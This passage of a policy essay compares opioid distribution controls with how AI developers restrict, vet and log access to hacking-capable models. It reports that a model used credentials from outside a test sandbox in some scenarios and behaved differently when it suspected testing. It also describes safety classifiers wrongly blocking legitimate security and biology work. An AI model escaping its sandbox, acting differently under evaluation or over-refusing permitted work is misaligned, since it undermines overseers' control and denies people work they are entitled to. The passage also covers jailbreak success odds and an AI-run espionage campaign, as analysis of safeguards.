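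Thresholds can also obstruct the treatment of addiction. Buprenorphine is an opioid that relieves craving and withdrawal with a lower risk of overdose than heroin or oxycodone. It is a controlled drug, so distributors monitor orders for it too. Suppose a pharmacy supplies 10 buprenorphine patients with 60 tablets each a month, and its threshold is three times its usual order, the rule AmerisourceBergen once used. A new addiction clinic opens nearby and sends another 40 patients:

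| | Patients | Tablets a month |
|---|---|---|
| Usual order | 10 | 600 |
| Threshold | 30 | 1,800 |
| Needed after the clinic opens | 50 | 3,000 |

Twenty patients can't get their medicine until the distributor raises the limit. The software can't easily distinguish the clinic from a pill mill, because orders for one opioid have suddenly multiplied and most of the prescriptions come from one doctor. Some patients may also travel a long way and pay cash. A person has to investigate, and a distributor that fears a penalty for being wrong has little reason to hurry.

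A distributor can also stop supplying a pharmacy altogether. If the planned clearinghouse shares that decision with other distributors, a pharmacy dropped by mistake may struggle to find a new supplier for its patients.

Much of the evidence that thresholds are causing such harm is anecdotal, including complaints in the public comments on DEA's 2026 quotas. People who got their tablets without trouble had no reason to comment, so the comments can't show how common the problem is.

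To measure the effect of thresholds, researchers would need to know how many orders distributors cut, for which drugs, and how many of those orders were legitimate. They would also need to follow the patients to see who found another pharmacy, missed doses or overdosed. The distributors have the order data, and insurers or state PDMPs could supply much of the rest.

### The case for fewer new users

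Defenders of tight control can accept most of this and still argue that the controls were justified. In their view, anyone already addicted in 2010 was at high risk whatever regulators did, but a tablet that is harder to crush, or a doctor who prescribes less, may keep other people from becoming addicted. The harm to existing users would then fade as they recover or die, while the number of addictions prevented would grow every year.

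States with triplicate prescription forms had lower death rates, which gives this argument some support. But those states had the forms before many people were addicted to OxyContin, when restricting the supply was much safer.

The predicted benefit of the 2010 tablet had not appeared by 2017. Powell and Pacula tested for it using records of people entering addiction treatment for the first time. With fewer new addictions, first admissions should have fallen in the more exposed states, but admissions for heroin, and for opioids in general, rose faster there. This evidence is imperfect because people often enter treatment years after they start using a drug, and some states report admissions inconsistently.

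Evans and colleagues roughly estimate that the new tablet might eventually prevent 120 opioid and heroin deaths a year. They warn that the transition could take a decade or more, because heroin users who die of an overdose do so on average five to ten years after they start using. Fentanyl would reduce the benefit further. But their estimate covers only one brand, so it is not a fair measure of what all the prescribing controls achieved together.

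In simple terms, tight control saves lives overall if

N × a > S × b

where N is the number of people it keeps from becoming addicted, a is the risk of death each of them avoids, S is the number of existing users and patients it cuts off, and b is the risk it adds for each of them. The studies of reformulation and tapering mostly concern S and b. N is much harder to estimate, because nobody can identify the people who would have become addicted but didn't.

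Comparing generations at the same age would help show whether tighter control prevented addiction. Someone who was 12 in 2010 had little chance to become addicted to the old OxyContin and would now be in their late twenties. If tighter control worked, people in this group should have fewer overdoses than earlier generations had at that age, and the improvement should be largest in states that had the most OxyContin misuse. Fentanyl makes any drug use more deadly, so researchers would need to count new addictions as well as deaths.

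The most useful evidence on how patients are affected would come from a trial that randomly assigned people on long-term opioids to keep their dose or to be offered a slow, supported taper, and measured pain, daily functioning and overdoses. States could also introduce new limits in some places before others and link prescription records to death records from the start. Both would show how much of the harm comes from cutting people off and how much a regulator could avoid by restricting new prescriptions while letting existing patients continue.

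## Who controls access to powerful AI models, and what do they gain by refusing it?

Purdue sold the original OxyContin for fourteen years before it made the tablets harder to crush, and by then many people depended on them. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of AI models, have withheld some of their newest models' capabilities from the public since release. The tightest limits are on hacking. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank repair it or help a thief break in, and the request may look the same in both cases.

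### One model, two sets of permissions

Anthropic sells its most capable model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is for vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable's classifiers, programs that detect high-risk requests, block most biology research, penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses) and the writing of exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that an older Anthropic model answers the blocked requests instead.

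Anthropic introduced this arrangement in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Shortly before, it had written that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. At the launch, it said it was still improving the safeguards and trying to reduce false positives.

OpenAI divides access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra is the first model the company has rated Critical for cybersecurity. A model gets that rating if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that the version on public sale refuses advanced hacking tasks.

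OpenAI tested how Astra responds to attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help. It refused 91.5 percent of them, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried twenty times would get through at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 83 percent.

The calculation shows why a developer can't rely on refusals alone and needs to notice accounts that keep trying. It is simplified, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers and stricter behaviour for accounts it considers risky.

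OpenAI gives approved users greater capabilities through Daybreak, its trusted access programme. The first tier, Daybreak Blue, removes the classifiers for defensive work, although the model itself still refuses some requests. Daybreak Red adds models specially trained for security work, including offensive testing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results from an internal test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of the requests, the same model under Daybreak Blue 2.0 percent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, 95.0 percent. Access to help with this kind of work therefore depends almost entirely on whom OpenAI admits to Red. OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber's successor, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of Red customers in November, according to The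 Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

### Who gets in, and on what evidence

Anthropic vets security professionals in three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes in detail:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, analysis of malicious software | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
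| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Who decides | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual needs a passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm must also provide one further proof, such as a recognised accreditation or credit for a recently catalogued software flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply a redacted report, contract or client reference.

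These proofs work much like a medical licence. They show that the applicant exists and has the skills, but little about what it will do with the model. Florida's pill mills employed doctors with valid registrations, and a dishonest firm could likewise employ certified testers.

Applicants also attest to their security measures, some of which Anthropic can enforce itself. For example, if an organisation exceeds its number of approved users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. For other measures, such as background checks on staff, Anthropic relies largely on the applicant's word, as the DEA did when doctors applied for a registration.

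An applicant for access to an AI model describes its own need, and the company selling the service decides whether to believe it. No independent professional fills the prescriber's role. But part of that need is easier to verify than a patient's pain. A penetration test is legitimate if the system's owner has agreed to it, and the owner can confirm this. Anthropic requires in-house red teams, which attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses, to confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. An approval submitted before each test would be the closest equivalent to a prescription, but Anthropic's published rules don't require red teams to submit one.

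An applicant that Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days. This is fair to an honest researcher who sent the wrong document, although it also gives a dishonest one another chance to improve the story. DEA let doctors reapply the day after they lost a registration, but the agency then had to prove its case again, whereas Anthropic can refuse an applicant without a hearing.

The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists "the risk that advanced capabilities could be diverted" among the reasons for refusing an applicant. Drug regulators use the same word, "diverted". Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI supplies NATO's communications agency, and OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* puts NATO's use at up to 300 billion tokens a month. Tokens are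 the fragments of text by which developers measure and bill use. The two companies have no common rule for such customers, so an organisation's access may depend on which company it asks.

OpenAI describes its checks more briefly. It verifies identities, monitors use and requires legal attestations. Since September, it has also required individuals in Daybreak to use a hardware security key. The US government and companies in the trusted access programme were among the first to test Astra's full hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

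Vetting customers doesn't stop a model from doing things nobody asked for, a danger that opioid tablets never posed. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the models could solve only by escaping a deliberately weakened sandbox, or closed test environment. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of the scenarios, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1. But it was also more likely than other recent Claude models to suspect that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in real use.

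### From developer to user

A model may pass through several companies on the way to its users, and their roles correspond roughly to those in the drug supply chain:

| Drug supply chain | AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Developer, such as Anthropic | Keeps the model and sells only its use |
| Distributor | Cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft's Azure | The developer can also sell directly |
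| Pharmacy | Reseller or application builder | Can deliver results without giving customers the model |
| Prescriber | None | The developer judges the customer's need |
| Patient | Customer organisation and its staff | One approval can cover many people |
| DEA | Mostly the developer | The US government helps review only the top tier of Anthropic's programme |

When a company buys directly from Anthropic, Anthropic makes the model, delivers it, vets the customer and monitors the use, as if Purdue had also run the wholesaler, the pharmacy and the ARCOS database. One advantage is that nobody has to piece together a customer's purchases from several distributors' records. The drawback is that no second company has a duty to question Anthropic's decision, as a pharmacist must question a doctor's.

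Cloud platforms add another company to the chain, and some are both distributors and customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic's models, and they were also among the first companies to receive Mythos Preview, the first model of the Mythos class, for their own defence.

The two developers have different terms on Amazon Bedrock, a service that gives Amazon's cloud customers access to models from several companies. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announces that both Daybreak tiers are available there. Anthropic offers its verification programme on Bedrock only to organisations already exempt from its data retention rule, because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags. Anthropic is giving up some sales through a major partner to keep that review.

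Companies that build applications on these models face tighter limits. Anthropic approves customers to use its model on their own code and systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate permission for each service, and those clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products in which customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers instruct it. OpenAI's partners, including Accenture and CrowdStrike, may use its models in their services, but *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) specifies that access to the models stays with the partner.

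A developer can require a security firm to give clients only a list of flaws and keep the model to itself. A drug distributor couldn't impose a similar condition on a pharmacy, which has to hand over the tablets. The developer still depends on the firm to report honestly who the client is and whether the client owns the system being tested.

Anthropic itself sells a similar service, Claude Security, which scans code for flaws. Companies on its Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without joining the verification programme.

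### False accounts and resold access

Some people get access to AI models through other people's accounts or accounts registered to fictitious customers. In early 2025 Microsoft described a group that had used stolen customer credentials to reach AI models on Azure and sold the access to others, who used it to make harmful images. To the platform, these users look like ordinary paying customers, much as a forged prescription with a real doctor's name looks valid to a pharmacist.

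In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said they wanted the answers to train their own models. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, and it said unauthorised resellers had provided access.

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which may not look unusual. A developer that checked each account separately could miss the pattern, just as four distributors could each miss a pharmacy that split its orders between them. Anthropic could compare the accounts because they were all on its service. But it competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders can't verify its count.

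### What a refusal costs the developer

Developers charge by use, as distributors charged by the tablet. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives starting prices of $8 per million tokens that a customer sends and $40 per million that the model writes. Suppose a security firm sends a billion tokens a month and gets 200 million back. It pays

1,000 × $8 + 200 × $40 = $16,000 a month,

or $192,000 a year. If a tenth of this is hacking work that needs Mythos, and the firm does the rest on Fable at the same price, a refusal costs Anthropic $19,200 a year. If the firm takes offence and moves everything to OpenAI, it costs the full $192,000.

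For opioid distributors, too, losing an account was worse than losing a single order. But Anthropic can still sell Fable to a customer it has refused Mythos, whereas a pharmacist who turned away an oxycodone prescription had no safer version of the drug to offer. Refused applicants can also try the other developer, and Anthropic's published rules include no provision for warning competitors about them.

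The harm from misuse of AI models falls mainly on third parties, such as a hospital when an attacker locks its records. A penalty deters a company only if its expected cost exceeds what the company gains from the violation. An opioid distributor risks a fine of up to $100,000 for each suspicious order it fails to report. AI developers face no comparable schedule of fines for approving an unsuitable customer, and it is unclear how far courts would hold them liable for what that customer does.

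Developers have some reasons to refuse that distributors lacked. An attack traced to a well-known model would make the news, whereas few people in Kermit, West Virginia, would have known which wholesaler supplied the pharmacy. A developer can also cut off an account centrally, but a distributor can't recall tablets that customers have taken home.

The government can also stop sales. In June 2026 the United States blocked foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their release, according to Techzine. Anthropic made Mythos 5 temporarily unavailable, then restored it to some US organisations with the government's approval. The company therefore has a commercial reason to keep officials confident in its controls.

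Both developers have also accepted restrictions that probably cost them sales. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but offered it to selected partners and more than 40 other organisations rather than putting it on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) commits up to $100 million in usage credits to them. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. McKesson's Aurora centre, by contrast, began reporting suspicious orders in large numbers only after DEA agents inspected it.

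It is hard to tell how much developers lose through these restrictions, because selective access is also a business. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes it as a way to control the most capable models while still making money from them. Fortune reports that OpenAI considers sales of defensive security a critical source of revenue, and that the limited launch gave the company time to add computing capacity for a very large model. Access is also more valuable to vetted customers because it gives them an advantage over competitors without it.

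The number of requests a developer blocks is also hard to interpret. In Anthropic's early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than its predecessor, according to Help Net Security. The drop was about 60 percent for cybersecurity and 40 percent for biology, which implies that roughly three quarters of the earlier blocks concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the classifiers now interrupt fewer honest users. But looser classifiers would also block fewer requests, just as higher thresholds reduced the number of orders McKesson had to review. An outsider would need to know how many harmful requests got through to tell which explanation is correct.

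### A lead of about four months

People whom OpenAI and Anthropic refuse can turn to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that these models were about four months behind closed ones. The gap may be different for hacking.

OxyContin users who switched to heroin got a more dangerous drug, whereas an attacker who switches to an open-weight model gets a weaker tool, at least for a few months. However, no developer logs the attacker's requests or can close the attacker's account.

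A lead of a few months is useful if defenders use it to repair software. By April 2026 Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, covered 948 potential flaws and cost $1.2 million, according to TechCrunch's figures in The Vanguard USA. That is about $1,270 per potential flaw. Once a system's owner installs the update that repairs a flaw, an attacker can't use that flaw against the system, even with a much better model.

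Mozilla has used successive Claude models to search Firefox for bugs, and one of its engineers reports that each round has left fewer and subtler ones. But Mythos 5.2 still scored roughly twice as high as Mythos 5.1 on measures of vulnerability discovery in Firefox, so each new generation of models may require another round of repairs.

The lead does little for systems whose owners never install updates. It also gives no lasting control over the capability, because a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If Anthropic's description of the fraudulent accounts is right, those accounts may also have shortened the lead, since all three companies it accused release open-weight models.

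### What restriction costs defenders

Defenders lose part of this lead while they wait for approval. Anthropic aims to review applications for Red Team Access within two weeks, which is more than a tenth of a four-month lead, and it says high demand is currently slowing reviews. A long queue at least suggests that Anthropic isn't approving everyone just to save time.

Many cyber defenders have been facing high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. The safeguards may mistakenly block legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. Biologists face similar interruptions on Fable and have to apply to a separate verification programme.

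The rules are hardest on people who work alone. Anthropic offers individuals only Defense Access, so an independent researcher who writes exploits to prove that a flaw is real may not qualify for the necessary tier. Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who remove the safeguards from open-weight models. They are like patients in pain whom a nervous pharmacist turned away. Their complaint is a good reason to approve real defenders faster, but not to open the strongest models to everyone, because attackers would get them too.

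Both companies subsidise access for defenders. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to discounted access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offers $35 million in credits for open-source security. These subsidies make the models more affordable but don't help defenders who can't prove who they are.

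In July 2026, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it may also ask Claude users outside these programmes for identity documents and biometric data. Techzine points out that the policy doesn't explain when Anthropic will ask for them.

### Who checks the gatekeeper?

The DEA could inspect a distributor and suspend its registration, though it rarely did. Outside checks on AI developers mostly cover their models. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. Such tests can show what a model does, but not whether the developer gave the right customers access.

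The US government and Anthropic review individual applicants together, but only for Specialized Access. Existing members of Project Glasswing moved into that tier without new approval for current models. The government is also among the first to test Astra's full hacking abilities, so it has an interest in both getting and limiting access.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. These developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own plan. Such a rule would help with a company like McKesson, which didn't fully follow the compliance programme it had designed. The rule is less useful if the plan itself is weak, and the law doesn't require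 an independent audit.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers don't specifically cover customer vetting, so the Commission would probably have to treat poor vetting as a failure to control the model's risks.

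Another proposal, made by the US Commerce Department in January 2024, would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could be used for cyberattacks. Know-your-customer checks like these could make cloud providers gatekeepers for some open-weight models. The developer doesn't monitor someone who runs such a model on rented machines, but the cloud provider at least knows who is paying. The checks wouldn't affect anyone who runs a model on their own hardware. Cloud providers also earn money from use, so they have the same reason as opioid distributors to avoid questioning customers closely.

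To judge how well a developer vets its customers, an auditor would have to examine individual cases. It could draw a random sample of approved applicants, confirm their certificates with the issuing bodies and check that they screen their staff. It would also need a sample of refusals, because a developer can make its record look safe by turning away small firms and independent researchers. These applicants currently have little recourse. A DEA registrant can ask for a hearing and then go to a federal court, while Anthropic's programme rules offer a refused applicant only the chance to apply again.

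## What must usage logs do to prevent misuse of AI models?

Vetting can't show what an approved customer will later do with a model, and developers don't vet most users of their ordinary models. To find misuse by either group, a provider needs a usage log, which records what each user sent to a model and what the model returned. DEA's ARCOS system records only drug shipments, but a usage log can hold the full conversation, as though DEA had a transcript of every visit to a doctor.

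The drug records did little to prevent diversion unless someone combined them, searched them, reported what looked wrong and acted on the reports. An AI provider has to do the same with its usage logs, which are far more sensitive than the drug records.

### What providers keep

By default, OpenAI keeps the prompts and responses that pass through its API, the interface businesses use to connect their own software to a model, for up to 30 days. It also keeps the results of its classifiers, and it can store all of this for longer if the law requires it or if it needs the data to protect its services or other people. Anthropic deletes most API data within 30 days too. If its classifiers flag a conversation as breaking its rules, it may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*

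The same periods apply to flagged chats on personal Claude plans. Users on these plans can delete a conversation, and Anthropic then removes it from its systems within 30 days. If they let Anthropic train on their chats, the company may keep copies without their names for up to five years, according to its article *How long do you store my data?*

The rules change when a customer buys a model through a cloud platform:

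| Model and seller | What the seller stores to detect abuse | For how long | Whose staff may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models on Amazon Bedrock | Flagged traffic | Up to 30 days | Nobody's (automated checks only) |
| Claude Fable on Amazon Bedrock | All traffic | Up to 30 days | Amazon's |
| Most of Google's own models on Google Cloud | Flagged prompts | Up to 90 days | Google's |
| Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra on Google Cloud | All traffic | Up to 30 days | Google's |
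| OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure | A sample, after signs of abuse | Up to 30 days | Microsoft's |

The Amazon rows come from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* and the Google rows from Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. The description of Azure's sampling comes from Microsoft. Azure's 30-day figure comes from *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025), a Microsoft employee's answer on a support forum.

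Contracts create further exceptions. Google doesn't log flagged prompts from customers who have signed its Cloud Master Agreement, unless they use certain advanced models. Microsoft lets approved customers turn off storage and human review. Automated checks can continue, but Microsoft warns that they may detect misuse less accurately without human review.

A developer may therefore see little of what customers do with its model on someone else's platform. Microsoft doesn't pass Azure prompts to OpenAI, and Amazon doesn't pass Bedrock prompts to any developer. Amazon's restriction is new for Claude. In June 2026, customers who wanted Fable 5 on Bedrock had to let Amazon send their prompts to Anthropic, whose staff could review them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). By November, Amazon was keeping the data and doing any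 human review itself, as AWS's *Data retention* describes. The rules of Anthropic's verification programme still treat Bedrock as unable to support human review of safety flags, so either the companies mean different kinds of review or one of the documents is out of date.

On Azure, Anthropic runs Claude and processes the data as what Microsoft calls the "data processor", and automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's safety team. InfoQ (2026) quotes a consultant who says a large Dutch bank forbids the use of Claude on Azure for this reason. Google tells customers who want Fable 5 to allow data sharing with Anthropic, while Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's software examines the data there without copying it elsewhere.

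### Contracts that leave no log

Many banks, hospitals and law firms bought AI services on condition of zero data retention, meaning the provider discards each prompt and response after processing them. Classifiers still check each request as it arrives, but the provider has no history to search for patterns of misuse. OpenAI makes these customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its rules.

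On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that classifiers can detect some attacks, such as espionage and data extortion, only by examining many requests together. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for instance, the automated systems flag it, and a log they can't alter records each access.

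Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on the model. Anthropic had written in a risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". Opioid distributors faced the same problem when a pharmacy they refused could buy from a rival.

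On 19 August, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero retention for its most advanced models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's rule. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and planned to release an early version on 23 November.

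In both Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems, the customer can keep the log in cloud storage it controls, and the developer's software scans the log for patterns. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that Anthropic's software will run occasional 15-minute scans. If the software finds a possible problem, the customer gets an alert with details of the conversations involved and decides what to do. Anthropic gets an alert too, but can't open the conversations. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of the suspected activity, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It can use this information to decide whether to act against the customer, who can appeal and choose to share the underlying records.

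These designs solve a problem for a bank, whose staff are already cleared to see its confidential files. They should also work well against stolen passwords, because the customer is the victim and wants to catch the thief. They are weaker if the customer is the wrongdoer or would rather not know about the misuse, because a developer that sees only an alert can't check the customer's explanation. DEA investigators had a similar difficulty with suspicious order reports that gave no reason for the suspicion.

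Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* doesn't explain whether the software can compare one customer's log with another's. If it can't, misuse that involves accounts at several companies will be harder to spot than it was when Anthropic held all the logs.

Some customers have no log for now. Anthropic lets eligible companies use Fable with zero retention for their internal applications until they can move to the new system, and on Bedrock that exemption runs until the end of 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the company's real-time classifiers still apply to these customers and that Anthropic may withdraw the exemption in response to misuse.

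Similarly, OpenAI can, after written notice, make particular models ineligible for a customer's zero-retention terms if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and read the content its classifiers flag. Giving notice is fair to honest customers, but dishonest ones also learn from it that OpenAI is looking for misuse.

Neither company had published an independent audit of its design by September. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper that outsiders can criticise, but it isn't a substitute for testing the system.

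### An espionage campaign in the logs

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software. Its November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions.

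Many of the individual tasks looked like routine security work, so checking each request separately was not enough. But the whole campaign ran through one company's service, and at its peak Claude was making thousands of requests, often several a second. Anthropic needed a stored record to connect them. The case is good evidence for keeping logs, although it rests on Anthropic's own account. Outside security researchers complained that the report gave too little technical detail for others to verify it or search their own networks for the same intruders.

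Anthropic had no such view of what the group did elsewhere. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report describes groups that used more than one company's models, each for a different part of an operation. OpenAI also reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules since it began reporting on them in February 2024. Public reports like this one warn other providers, but usually after the operation has ended.

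Providers have also begun to share information privately. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Anthropic said in August 2025 that it had given partners technical indicators of an attack in which a criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. These voluntary exchanges cover cases a company has already found and don't give anyone a combined record in which to look for new ones.

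A shared database like the one planned for opioids would be harder to build for AI. Distributors only need to pool quantities, but AI providers would have to pool the text of requests, because the number of requests means very little without it. That would expose the private conversations of millions of people. Providers could more easily share facts about accounts they have banned for serious misuse, such as payment details or the internet addresses used in an attack. Even then, one company's mistake could shut an innocent person out of every major service.

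### A detector that is right 99 percent of the time

A provider that has usage records still has to find the few that show misuse. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 100 of them malicious. Its detector catches 99 percent of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Innocent | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

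The detector flags about 10,100 accounts, and the share that are malicious is

99 ÷ 10,100 ≈ 1 percent.

If the provider banned every flagged account automatically, it would cut off about a hundred innocent customers for each malicious one. If reviewers spent 15 minutes on each flagged account, they would need about 2,500 hours. The detector is very good by most standards, but most of its alarms are false because malicious accounts are so rare. Risk scores for opioid patients have the same problem.

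A second check that also catches 99 percent of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent ones would leave about 98 malicious and 100 innocent accounts, few enough for people to examine properly. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but two classifiers trained on similar examples will tend to misjudge the same novelist or security researcher.

At the same rates, a company with 20,000 accounts that reviews its own alerts under one of the new zero-retention arrangements would get about 20 false alarms and have, on average, 0.2 malicious accounts. Roughly four in five such companies would have no malicious accounts, so every alert their staff reviewed would be false. Staff may well stop taking alerts seriously. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that a regulated firm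 now has to staff the alert queue itself.

Opioid diversion was easier to detect than AI misuse because the worst cases involved enormous quantities. Cardinal's Lakeland centre sent one CVS store in Sanford about 26 times as much oxycodone as it sent its average Florida pharmacy. A limit of ten times the average would have caught that store and flagged few legitimate pharmacies. Some AI misuse also involves high volume, including GTG-1002's requests and the thousands of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic says were copying Claude's answers. But a person who asks for help with a weapon or describes a planned attack may need only one conversation, and their amount of use would look ordinary.

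### Looking for patterns without reading the chats

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Clio*. It works roughly as follows:

1. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details.
2. Software groups similar summaries, and Claude gives each group a title and description.
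3. The system discards groups that come from too few people or conversations.
4. Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information before analysts see them.

In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with about 94 percent accuracy. Clio also found a network of automated accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search engines. Together the accounts were plainly abusing the service, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

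Clio also helped identify over-blocking. When the researchers compared its groups of conversations with the decisions of Anthropic's ordinary classifiers, they found harmless conversations that the classifiers had wrongly flagged, including some about fights in the game Dungeons & Dragons. A provider that looks only for missed misuse would not find these errors.

Anthropic has since used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude at work, and to investigate misuse such as political influence campaigns. The investigations give users less privacy. An economist needs only the groups, but an investigator who wants to ban someone has to trace the group back to an account. Users' privacy then depends on who may make that link and whether anyone checks them.

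Clio's third step discards small groups, which protects the privacy of a person with an unusual illness but can also hide an unusual threat. Clio is therefore suited to finding coordinated misuse and can't replace a classifier that looks for a single dangerous conversation. Anthropic also left some customers out of the analysis, including organisations with zero-retention agreements.

The newer scanning systems come closer to examining single cases privately, since they can alert a customer without showing the text to the developer's staff. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* rightly objects that the developer's software still has to read the text. Whoever controls that software decides what counts as suspicious, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published its exact criteria. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the details would help people avoid detection,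 but an independent auditor could examine the criteria in confidence.

Attackers can also steal stored conversations, and courts can demand them. In 2025, the court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero retention, because it had never stored their data. A bank can buy that protection, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, it isn't available on personal ChatGPT plans, where someone might discuss an illness.

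### The Tumbler Ridge account

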